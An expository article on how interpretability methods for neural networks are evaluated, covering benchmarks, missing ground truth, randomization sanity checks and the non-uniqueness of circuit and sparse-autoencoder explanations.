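# Benchmarks for interpretability methods, and the limits of applying the methods to very large models

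## What interpretability methods produce and what a benchmark would measure

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers create a network by designing a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good. The procedure doesn't produce a description of what those parameters do. Researchers have built many methods for working this out, but they have no agreed way to tell which methods are good.

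Much of this work concerns language models, programs that take in a text and assign a probability to every possible next word. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", as an English speaker would. Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task, with a drink in place of the apple, and it has become a standard test case for interpretability methods.

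### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. The lists then pass through twelve layers. Each layer computes an update to each list and adds it, so the list at any layer is the sum of the token's original numbers and the updates from all earlier layers. The numbers that the network computes while it processes an input are its activations, which change with every text, unlike its parameters.

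Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. The heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, move information between positions. A head at the final "to" gives a weight to each earlier token and copies information from the tokens with the largest weights. The neurons work on one position at a time. Each adds up its inputs with fixed weights and passes the sum through a non-linear function. After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. In the example sentence, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" measures how strongly the network favors the right name. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind, which makes the right name typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

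Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's reasoning that the network represents. They usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern across all 768 numbers that can be strongly or weakly present in a given activation. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, so that each neuron takes part in many features. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that polysemantic neurons can also arise when features do not outnumber neurons. Attention heads can also have several roles. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane,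 Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found only 14 that might have a single role.

### What the methods give for one sentence

Input attribution methods give each part of the input an importance score. A common method computes how much the output would change if the numbers representing each token changed slightly. For the example sentence, one would expect high scores on "Mary" and both occurrences of "John", and a low score on "store". These scores take little compute to produce and are easy to read, but they don't show how the network uses the words. A high score on "John" is equally consistent with a network that treats John as a candidate answer and one that uses the repetition of "John" to rule him out.

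A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off activations. One could collect the activations at the final "to" from thousands of similar sentences, label each with the correct name, and train a probe to recover the name. The result is an accuracy figure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, similarly trained a logistic regression on activations at layer 8 to predict whether GPT-2 small would get a sentence wrong. Given one failed and one successful sentence, the classifier ranked the failed one as higher risk about 93% of the time. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that a result like this establishes only a correlation, because activations can contain information that the rest of the network never uses.

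Probes find only what researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and a decoder *D* rebuilds the activation from them. In the standard version, training minimizes

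‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalizes the total size of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The hope is that each latent matches one feature, and researchers usually guess which one by reading the texts on which the latent is most active.

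In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents on activations at the final "to" in layer 9. For each of the sixteen names in his sentences, he found at least one latent that was strongly active when that name was the correct answer and only weakly active when it was the giver's name. A "Mary" latent would therefore be active on the example sentence. Kissane and colleagues found latents with subtler meanings in the outputs of earlier attention layers. One was "duplicate token that previously followed 'and'", which describes the second "John". They tested this interpretation without the autoencoder. When they substituted layer outputs from sentences with different names and extra filler text, but with the repeated name still on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained, compared with 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside".

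A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Researchers find circuits by intervening on components. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another input to see how the output changes. For example, one can run GPT-2 small on the same sentence about Jane and Tom, copy in a single head's output from the run about Mary and John, and check whether the prediction moves towards "Mary". On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is full restoration of the original preference, Munigety measured 1.02 for head 9 in layer 9 and 0.32 for the next best head.

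That head belongs to the circuit Wang and colleagues had described four years earlier. By their account, the circuit's 26 heads find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Some heads detect that "John" is a repeat. Others use this signal to shift the attention of the "name mover" heads, including head 9 in layer 9, away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. This circuit is closer to an explanation in the ordinary sense than any other output described so far, though it covers one narrow behaviour and leaves most of the network's neurons unexamined.

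Finally, an activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Given the activation at the final "to", it might return "a sentence about a gift, about to name the recipient, Mary". In one recent design, the natural language autoencoder, one model writes the description and another rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The two are trained together so that the rebuilt activation is close to the original. These descriptions are easier to read than the other methods' outputs, but they can contain false statements about the text the target model was processing.

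### What a benchmark fixes

A benchmark is a test with fixed tasks, fixed data, a fixed metric and a fixed set of competitors, preferably including a simple baseline that a new method must beat. The running example shows why all of these have to be fixed. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gets the task right 99.3% of the time, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi report 79.7%. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Wang's group counted a success whenever the right name was more probable than the wrong one, whereas Moghadasi and Ghaderi required the first word that the model wrote to be the right name. The choice of sentences also matters. In 45 of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 sentences the gift was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those but on only 19 of the other 255.

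The best-known benchmark in machine learning is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by people. From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest asked programs to sort them into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network brought the error rate down to about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up, and within a few years most of computer vision had switched to neural networks without first having to settle arguments about theory. Public scores made weak ideas easy to spot quickly, and small gains could accumulate because every group tested its programs on the same images. Language models later got benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics and programming. Sharkey and colleagues describe benchmarking as a proven route to incremental progress elsewhere in machine learning, and they would like interpretability methods to be tested against explanations known to be correct.

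ImageNet had two advantages over a benchmark for interpretability methods. People could look at a photograph and write down the right answer, and every entry produced the same kind of output, a label. The output of an interpretability method may be a score for each word, a classifier, a dictionary of directions, a diagram of components or a paragraph of English.

### Why one score is not enough

A single finding can also do well on one reasonable test and badly on another. Moghadasi and Ghaderi searched 24,576 latents of an existing sparse autoencoder for those that were more active when GPT-2 small failed. The top result was a latent with the automatic label "cryptographic keys", which was on average about 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones. It was an excellent warning sign, but it had simply picked up the word "keys". When they ablated it, the model's accuracy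 on the "keys" sentences did not recover but fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. The hundred best latents together predicted failure no better than a classifier trained on the raw activations. When they generated new sets of sentences from five random seeds, this latent came top in only one. Whether it is a good finding depends on whether the goal was to predict failures, find their cause or establish a stable fact about the network.

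Munigety's name latents show the same split. The latent for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the correct answer as when he was the giver, yet ablating it lowered the logit difference by only 0.34. Ablating the latent for "Jane", which had a ratio of about 19, lowered it by 1.16. Across ten latents, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. Ten latents are too few to establish that the relation is negative, but the result casts doubt on selectivity as a measure of causal importance. In sentences reworded to the form "it was John who handed an apple to ...", the latents still distinguished sentences in which their name was the answer from sentences without that name, with no errors, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. They would therefore count as robust for monitoring the model but not for changing its behaviour.

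Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that the field lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation. Researchers also tune their methods to different objectives. They compare sparse autoencoders by how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct activations and how few latents they use, and circuit methods by how much of a behaviour the circuit reproduces or how fast the search runs. Improvements on these different measures can't be compared with each other, even when both methods serve the same purpose, such as steering a model's outputs. Barez and colleagues also object that researchers often show selected examples, omit simple baselines and report little about reproducibility, and that they tend to favour explanations that are plausible (convincing to a person) over explanations that are faithful (a match for what the network actually computes).

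Benchmarks do exist for particular kinds of output, among them MIB for circuits and SAEBench for sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues propose a wider frame, in which researchers would assess every method on five dimensions and report all five rather than the flattering ones:

- Attribution faithfulness: does the importance that a method assigns to a component match the effect of intervening on that component?
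- Completeness: how much of the behaviour do the identified components account for?
- Stability: does the finding survive changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase?
- Causal validity: are the components necessary, sufficient and specific for the behaviour?
- Human interpretability: can people understand the explanation and use it, for example to predict what the model will do?

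This is a clear improvement on a single number, but it is not yet a benchmark. The survey defines necessity, one part of causal validity, as 1 minus the ratio of the model's performance after ablation to its performance before. When Munigety ablated fifteen name latents together, the average logit difference dropped from 3.71 to 3.33, which gives a necessity of about 0.10. The share of correct answers dropped from 100% to 98.4%, which gives 0.016. Both figures follow the definition, but the first is about six times the second. Completeness varies even more, since it can mean the accuracy of the rebuilt activations for a sparse autoencoder and the share of the behaviour recovered for a circuit. Barez and colleagues call the frame "a starting point for standardisation, not a final answer", and acknowledge that other metrics may suit other contexts, that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical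 basis and that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies.

All the experiments on the example sentence used a model with 124 million parameters, small enough that Munigety ran his study on an ordinary processor in about twenty minutes. The models people now rely on are far larger. For any interpretability method, we therefore need to know how to tell whether it works and whether it still works on a very large model. These questions are hard to separate because most tests with a known right answer exist only for small or artificial networks.

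## Why there is no answer key for a trained network

Nobody can write an answer key for the inner workings of a trained network the way people did for ImageNet's photographs. The full list of multiplications and additions that produced an output is available and is, in one sense, the correct explanation, but no reader would learn anything from billions of lines of arithmetic. Researchers want a much shorter explanation, such as "the model rules out the name that occurs twice", and to score one they need ground truth, an independently known correct answer to check it against.

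### What causes the label and what the model uses

Ground truth can mean either the features that determine the label in the world or the features that influence the model's prediction, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. The two differ whenever a model relies on a spurious cue, something that merely happened to accompany the label in the training data.

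In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose. If it labels a husky in the snow as a wolf, an explanation that highlights the snow correctly shows what the classifier used, even though snow is not what makes an animal a wolf. An explanation that highlights the muzzle and ears is wrong about the classifier, although a zoologist might well use those features. A benchmark that scored methods by how well their highlights matched a human outline of the animal would give the wrong explanation the higher score.

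The same split exists for tabular data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies Shapley values, a popular input attribution method. To compute them, one reveals a person's features one at a time, records how much the model's expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. The method has an observational version, which uses the revealed features to guess the hidden ones, and an interventional version, which treats the hidden features as independent of the revealed ones.

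Suppose a model outputs a person's waist measurement in standard units and never sees their body mass index (BMI). The two measurements have a correlation of 0.8 in the population. For someone one unit above average on both, the interventional version gives waist an importance of 1 and BMI an importance of 0. In the observational version, revealing BMI first raises the expected waist measurement from 0 to 0.8, while revealing it second adds nothing. BMI therefore gets the average, 0.4, and waist gets 0.6. Chen and colleagues found this effect in health data on 25,535 people. Their model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and the observational version assigned importance to BMI even though the model didn't use it.

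That isn't necessarily a mistake. When Chen and colleagues modeled loan applications, changing the features that the interventional version ranked highest reduced the predicted risk of default far more than changing those the observational version ranked highest, and a rejected applicant would care about that reduction. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. The observational version recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only some of them. A biologist would prefer that ranking. Most interpretability research, however, is about the model, so an explanation should include the snow if the model uses it.

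One can try to measure what a model uses by removing part of the input and recording how the output changes:

importance of a part = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without that part)

It is difficult to measure how much the snow in a real photograph affects the wolf classifier. Removing the snow means filling the area with something else, and the classifier also responds to other light backgrounds, so the result would depend on the replacement. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by generating artificial data from which they can cleanly remove a component, such as the wings of a drawn bird. Other researchers build whole test models with known mechanisms. Even a perfect measurement of a component's effect would not show how the network combines its inputs, and several explanations of that may fit equally well.

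### Why a sensible explanation can be wrong

The muzzle explanation for the wolf classifier is plausible to people but not faithful to what the network computes. The snow explanation is faithful, but someone who assumed that the classifier worked properly might blame the method for it. A strange explanation can come from a bad method or a bad model, and you can't tell which by inspecting the explanation.

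An explanation can also seem sensible but be wrong or incomplete. People tend to judge explanations by how they would do the task themselves, but the main reason to interpret a model is to find out where it does something different. Sensible explanations can even contradict each other. If one method attributes a cat classifier's answer to ears and whiskers and another attributes it to eyes and tails, both seem sensible, but at least one has left out something important.

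Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* how easily pictures can mislead. A saliency map is an input attribution for an image, highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered to the classifier. They compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output, even though an edge detector uses no classifier and no training data. Edges usually trace the outline of the main object, so a viewer who expects an explanation for the label "bird" can mistake the bird's outline for one.

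It would help to try such methods on a complicated machine that people already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's early games console. Engineers know what each of the 6502's modules does, and a simulation recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors while the processor started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

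Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, much as interpretability researchers ablate components. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, which a particular game may or may not need at startup, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Next, they looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They found some with a strong relationship, but knew from the chip's design that the examples shown in the paper had no direct role in setting brightness. A statistical test for the flow of information correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip stores results,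 but failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.

These results were real and repeatable, and a researcher without the circuit diagram could have published them, but together they didn't explain how the chip works. The study shows that complete data and clean causal experiments don't guarantee a good explanation. It can't show that the same tools fail on brains or neural networks, because a chip differs from both in many ways. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Circuit researchers try to get closer to that condition by studying narrow tasks such as indirect object identification.

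### Testing a method on a random network

Even when researchers don't know the right answer, they can construct a case in which there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis reported places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations. It tested so many places that some passed by chance, and it didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any similar case in which a full analysis returns an explanation even though the system lacks the relevant mechanism.

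A network with random parameters is a convenient control because it has the same architecture as the trained network but has learned nothing. If a method gives equally convincing results on both, the results can't be evidence of something that the trained network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues made randomization a standard test for saliency maps. They took an image classifier trained on ImageNet and replaced its parameters with random numbers, block by block, from output to input. After each step, they computed new maps and compared them with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorize the wrong labels. These networks exceeded 95% accuracy on the training data but did no better than chance on new images.

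Simple gradients, which score each pixel by how much a slight change to it affects the output, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It also computes a gradient, but it discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the maps cleaner. Its maps hardly changed when all the network's weights were randomized, so they can't help someone debug the network.

For a third method, integrated gradients, the result depended on how the importance scores were compared. After several blocks had been randomized, the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar and the outline of a bird was still visible. But when the comparison included the sign of each pixel's importance, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the randomization began. The outline remained because the method multiplies something like a gradient by the input itself, which preserves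 the bird's shape even when the gradient is noise.

### From saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. For each of several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained autoencoders on the activations of the trained model and of several random versions. As a control, they also used a trained model that received fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that even repeated words had nothing in common.

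Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each autoencoder with a common automated procedure. A language model reads texts on which a latent is active and describes what the latent responds to. A language model then uses that description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts are the ones that activate the latent. In many settings the random models' scores were close to the trained model's, while the control scored near chance. The gap between random and trained models was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones, so validating the score on a small model may not justify relying on it for a large one.

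Many of the random models' latents responded to one particular token or a handful of them, so a description such as "the word 'apple'" would be accurate. Latents from the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they captured more abstract properties, but the score did not reflect this difference. It measured whether a latent had a describable pattern, which a random network can inherit from language. For example, suppose the input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of mostly zero coefficients and the columns of *D* are feature directions. A random layer that multiplies by *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same sparse coefficients along new directions. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it. They also stress that autoencoders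 may still capture more from a trained model than from a random one.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized the autoencoder. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models, three of four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common. Yet these autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, so an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right parts.

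They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the twelfth layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One baseline had a decoder with fixed random directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, so chance largely determined when each latent was active. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The scores below are for one popular design, with 160 latents active per token.

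| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and measures how well that latent alone predicts the concept. Guessing scores 0.5, so the random decoder achieved about 87% of the trained autoencoder's gain over guessing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance. The editing test swaps latent values between cities such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on the automated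 description test, and the trained one scored 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does best on all of them. The random encoder did much worse on descriptions, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

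The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its cosine limit of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, and a turn of 37 degrees could raise that to about 0.6, so the baseline has plenty of room to learn. A stricter version, with a limit of 0.95, allows only 18 degrees and still scored 0.637 on probing and 0.681 on editing. These metrics seem to detect training, but an autoencoder seems able to get most of the score with very little of it. A score of 0.72 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a random dictionary would get.

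*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such comparisons routine by statistically testing each finding against the same analysis of randomized networks. Twenty random networks are enough in principle, because if the trained network beats them all, the p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Other baselines are narrower. For example, randomizing one block can show whether a finding depends on what that block learned. Passing such a test rules out one kind of error, but the explanation may still be wrong in other ways.

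### What a failed check rules out

A method that works can also fail a test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that some failures in the 2018 study came from the choice of images. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains one digit on an empty background. A random network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network's map should highlight it because the digit determines the label. The two maps then look alike even if the method works.

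To distinguish these possibilities, they designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from the espresso's group and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and on the paired photographs the trained network's map focused on the espresso. Simple gradients did equally well, so the test no longer gave a reason to prefer them over guided backpropagation.

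This rebuts the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. But on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where many people would want to use the method, its maps barely changed after randomization. Yona and Greenfeld also judged their maps largely by eye, on selected examples. They accept that a method for debugging must depend on the model, but think the randomization test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

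A failed check therefore shows that a method is unsuitable for a particular use. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave an explanation the same. If a task requires sensitivity to such a change, the method is unsuitable, but it could still suit a task in which only the architecture matters. Similarly, the results on random transformers show that high description scores are not proof of learned computation, but someone who wants to find texts about a certain topic may not care whether the latent reflects learning. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

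### Evaluation as the central problem

Some AI safety researchers go further and regard evaluation as the field's central problem. They argue that without ground truth, researchers fall back on intuition and treat hypotheses as conclusions. Researchers who rely on intuition favor methods that explain simple mechanisms, because people recognize those, but the mechanisms that matter for safety may be complicated. Relying on intuition also encourages the selective examples that Barez and colleagues object to. A field that rewards such examples will produce methods that do impressively in the best case, but safety depends on the average or worst case.

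Quantitative measures don't by themselves make up for the lack of an answer key. Researchers often devise a new measure for each paper, which makes it easy to choose one that suits their method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, and several studies that found widely used ones unreliable. Other researchers score a method on the same quantity it was trained to optimize. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations should reconstruct them well, and the experiment with 3,200 known directions shows that little else may follow from good reconstruction.

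The proposed remedy is to judge an explanation as an engineer would, by how much it helps someone do something. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier seems to respond to dogs. A picture that strongly activates the neuron suggests a hypothesis, and dog photographs that activate it give weak support. A better test is to predict how the classifier will change without the neuron, then remove it and check the prediction. Benchmarks would turn such tests into shared tasks.

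Judging an explanation by its usefulness avoids the need for a complete answer key, but it still requires baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false findings if nobody compares them with results from a random network. A bad explanation can also be useful for one purpose. Removing the right transistor from the simulated chip would disable Donkey Kong and leave another game running, so the label "the Donkey Kong transistor" would be good enough for anyone who wanted to block that game. The label would still be wrong about what the transistor does, and it would probably fail as a guide to the next game.

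## Whether a network has a single correct explanation

When the correct explanation of a network isn't known, researchers can still test a proposed one by ablating or patching the components it mentions and checking whether the output changes as expected. Passing this test would be strong evidence for an explanation if no other explanation could pass. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the data. If all you know about two numbers is that they add up to ten, neither is identifiable, and measuring the sum more precisely won't help. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

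They argue that current standards don't make explanations identifiable. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers accept an explanation of a behaviour if it passes certain causal tests. For example, a proposed circuit must give the right outputs without the rest of the network.
2. Several explanations of the same behaviour pass these tests, and they contradict each other about what the parts of the network do.
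3. Explanations that contradict each other can't all be right.
4. Therefore, passing the tests doesn't show that an explanation is right.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. This premise is a claim about actual networks and tests, so experiments can support or undermine it, and one can also dispute how serious the contradictions are.

### Two networks small enough to check by hand

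The exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network below computes it with two neurons. The first neuron adds the inputs. The second adds them, subtracts 0.5 and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is three times the first neuron minus four times the second.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
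| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Suppose we explain each neuron as a true-or-false signal. We could say that the first neuron means "at least one input is 1" (true when its value is 1 or more) and the second means "both inputs are 1" (true only at 1.5). The output is 1 when the first signal is true and the second is false. We could also swap the labels, so that the first neuron means "both inputs are 1" (true only at 2) and the second means "at least one input is 1" (true at 0.5 or more). The two readings both give the right output for every input, but they contradict each other about what each neuron means.

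An intervention can show which labels are correct. If the network receives the inputs 0 and 1 but its first neuron is forced to 0, the output becomes −2, which is closer to 0 than to 1. This fits the original labels, because "at least one" is now false. With the swapped labels, "at least one" is still true and "both" is still false, so the output should have stayed at 1.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar example for circuits. Components A and B each copy the same input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If you ablate either component by setting it to 0, the other still gives the right output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, and since they are interchangeable, no preference that treats them alike can break it. A different intervention again helps to settle the question. If you force A to 1 while the input is 0, the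 network outputs 1, which would not happen if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both.

These cases are easy because we can see the whole network and pick the decisive intervention. In a large network, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it.

### Counting the explanations of one network

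Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched exhaustively for explanations. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates, much as we did above, and found an average of about 536 consistent labelings per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

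Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate variables. They tested the chosen neurons with interchange interventions, which use activation patching to swap the neurons' values and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. They tried only two algorithms, and both achieved perfect accuracy, with 159 different assignments of variables to neurons in total. This kind of intervention had settled the hand-made example, but here it left many candidates.

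As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network.

The counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but if a signal passes through several neurons in a row, each of them carries it. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise they added, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail.

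It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. Language models handle many tasks, so the same effect might reduce the number of explanations for them. On the other hand, a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, though those layers were only three neurons wide. The researchers say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. That's reasonable, but their experiments don't show that the problem persists at scale.

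### When any algorithm fits any network

The interchange interventions above replaced the values of whole neurons. But a feature may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often first apply an alignment map, which re-expresses an activation in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. According to the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if, under some such map, the network and the algorithm respond to interventions in the same way. The theory doesn't limit how complicated the map may be.

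*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables are unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, so the standard can't distinguish between those algorithms. The proof assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. Roughly, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input that produced the activation, computes what the algorithm would do, and supplies an activation that leads to the required output. The explanation then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

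Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm had a single intermediate variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. With a non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random parameters. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only when the model was fully trained.

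The problem did appear in a stricter test, where accuracy was low on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general mechanism, so researchers should at least check interchange results on new material.

### Different dictionaries from different seeds

Sparse autoencoders raise a related problem, because training starts from random parameters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairing that made the directions most similar overall. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity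 of at least 0.7 in both cases.

Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, shared only 30% of their roughly 131,000 latents. Two trained on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42%. Even among nine Pythia autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 on an automated test.

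Two different lists of features need not contradict each other, since each may be incomplete. But the result undermines the hope that one autoencoder will list everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's latents as a useful way to divide up activation space, without claiming that they are the model's own units. Overlap was higher for autoencoders with the standard penalty on coefficients than for the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients. It decreased with larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

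A larger study had less worrying results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though by a looser test that compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable latents did much less damage to the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

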